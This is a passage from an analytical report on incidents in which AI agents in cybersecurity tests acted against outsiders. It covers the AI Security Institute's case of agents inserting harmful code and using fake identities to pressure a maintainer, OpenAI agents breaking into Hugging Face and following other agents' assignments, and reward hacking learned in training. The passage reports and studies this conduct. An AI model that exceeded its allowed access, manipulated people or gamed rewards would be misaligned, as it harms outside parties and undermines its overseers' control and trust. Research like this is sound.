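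The UK AI Security Institute discovered its own case on 28 July and disclosed it in its *Incident Report*. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

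*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes a case in which agents tried to insert harmful code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempts failed, and the Institute knows of no resulting harm. This attack was the basis for the replayed scene in the previous section.

The OpenAI agents had mostly tried to fool automated systems, and METR found few attempts to deceive people. But the agents had a reason to manipulate the maintainer, who could approve or reject the code.

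Agents acted against outsiders in about 8% of the Institute's runs, compared with one in 23,500 of Anthropic's. We can't conclude that the Institute's agents were more inclined to do harm, because the Institute had deliberately given them internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins.

### Orders, faulty tests and learned habits

The simplest alternative to instrumental convergence as an explanation for these incidents is that the agents were following orders, since models in hacking tests are told to hack. Anthropic says it saw no model "pursuing a goal of its own", and that its models followed the test's instructions but were wrong about whether their surroundings were real. This explains much of what happened in Anthropic's tests, where the instructions didn't limit where the models could look for the flag.

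That explanation fits OpenAI's incident much less well. The instructions there ruled out other methods, and OpenAI itself calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The agent with the spreadsheet had not been told to hack anything. A false belief also doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real, although in two of its four runs it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. But some of OpenAI's agents may have been obeying each other, since a quarter of the joiners that METR examined mentioned an assignment from another agent.

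Other people blame the tests. The Institute listed five factors that may have contributed to its incident. Out-Law reports that the Institute had switched off some safeguards and hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet. OpenAI had given its agents impossible tasks, and Anthropic had unknowingly given its models internet access. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that its model's tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its previous level when the model had the instructions and software that customers get. Those instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, so the result agrees with the staged experiments in which one clear rule prevented most of the harm.

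Better tests would probably have prevented all three incidents. But a faulty test only gives an agent the opportunity to reach outsiders, or fails to forbid it, and doesn't explain why the agent would do so. If OpenAI's agents had seen no use for Hugging Face's data, they would have had no reason to break in, however badly OpenAI had isolated them.

The agents might also have learned such behaviour in training. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the attack and found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one case, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. Agents also tried to probe forbidden parts of the environment more often during one of these runs. The main model had trained while agents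 were already using an earlier message board and had unintended internet access. This is the best-documented explanation of OpenAI's incident, although OpenAI produced all the evidence for it.

A system can have both learned habits and instrumental reasons, because rewards can teach it that getting more access is useful. But a habit may persist when it no longer helps, while an agent that reasons about means and ends should drop a plan that isn't worth the risk. METR found signs of both. One agent cancelled an experiment it had prepared on the scorer after estimating that the experiment had less than a 5% chance of being useful and perhaps more than a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task. But many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face with no clear idea of how it would help them, which looks more like habit or imitation.

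It matters to outsiders whether the habit or the instrumental reason is stronger. Developers might get rid of a habit by no longer rewarding it, but an instrumental reason could return in any task where breaking into someone's systems was the best remaining way to succeed.

### Copies, running time and size

None of these incidents allows a comparison between a large model and a small one. In the Hugging Face attack, about 95% of the agents ran on one model and the other 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says the two models are comparable in scale, so size is unlikely to explain why one took part so much more than the other. OpenAI had trained the main model to be especially persistent, which may be part of the reason. But OpenAI hasn't published how many runs each model had, so we can't tell which model was more likely to join the attack.

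The attack does provide some evidence about two other kinds of scale, the number of copies and the computation used to run them. METR thinks that the agents on the message board together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a very long time to work. OpenAI found that agents with more computation for reasoning were more likely to use the message board. An agent that works for longer has more chances to run out of legitimate ideas and to discover other agents, so this finding doesn't mean that the agents with more computation wanted anything different.

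We also know only about incidents that someone noticed and chose to disclose. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. All the cases described here come from cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, so we can learn little from them about how often agents harm outsiders during ordinary work.

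Even the independent investigation depended on OpenAI. Three investigators worked at its offices for six days, OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR says that, apart from the omissions it marks, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. The Decoder reports that the investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which METR thinks such inquiries should try to establish. Finding out would require running the main model in new situations, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and says that its own researchers can't use it either.
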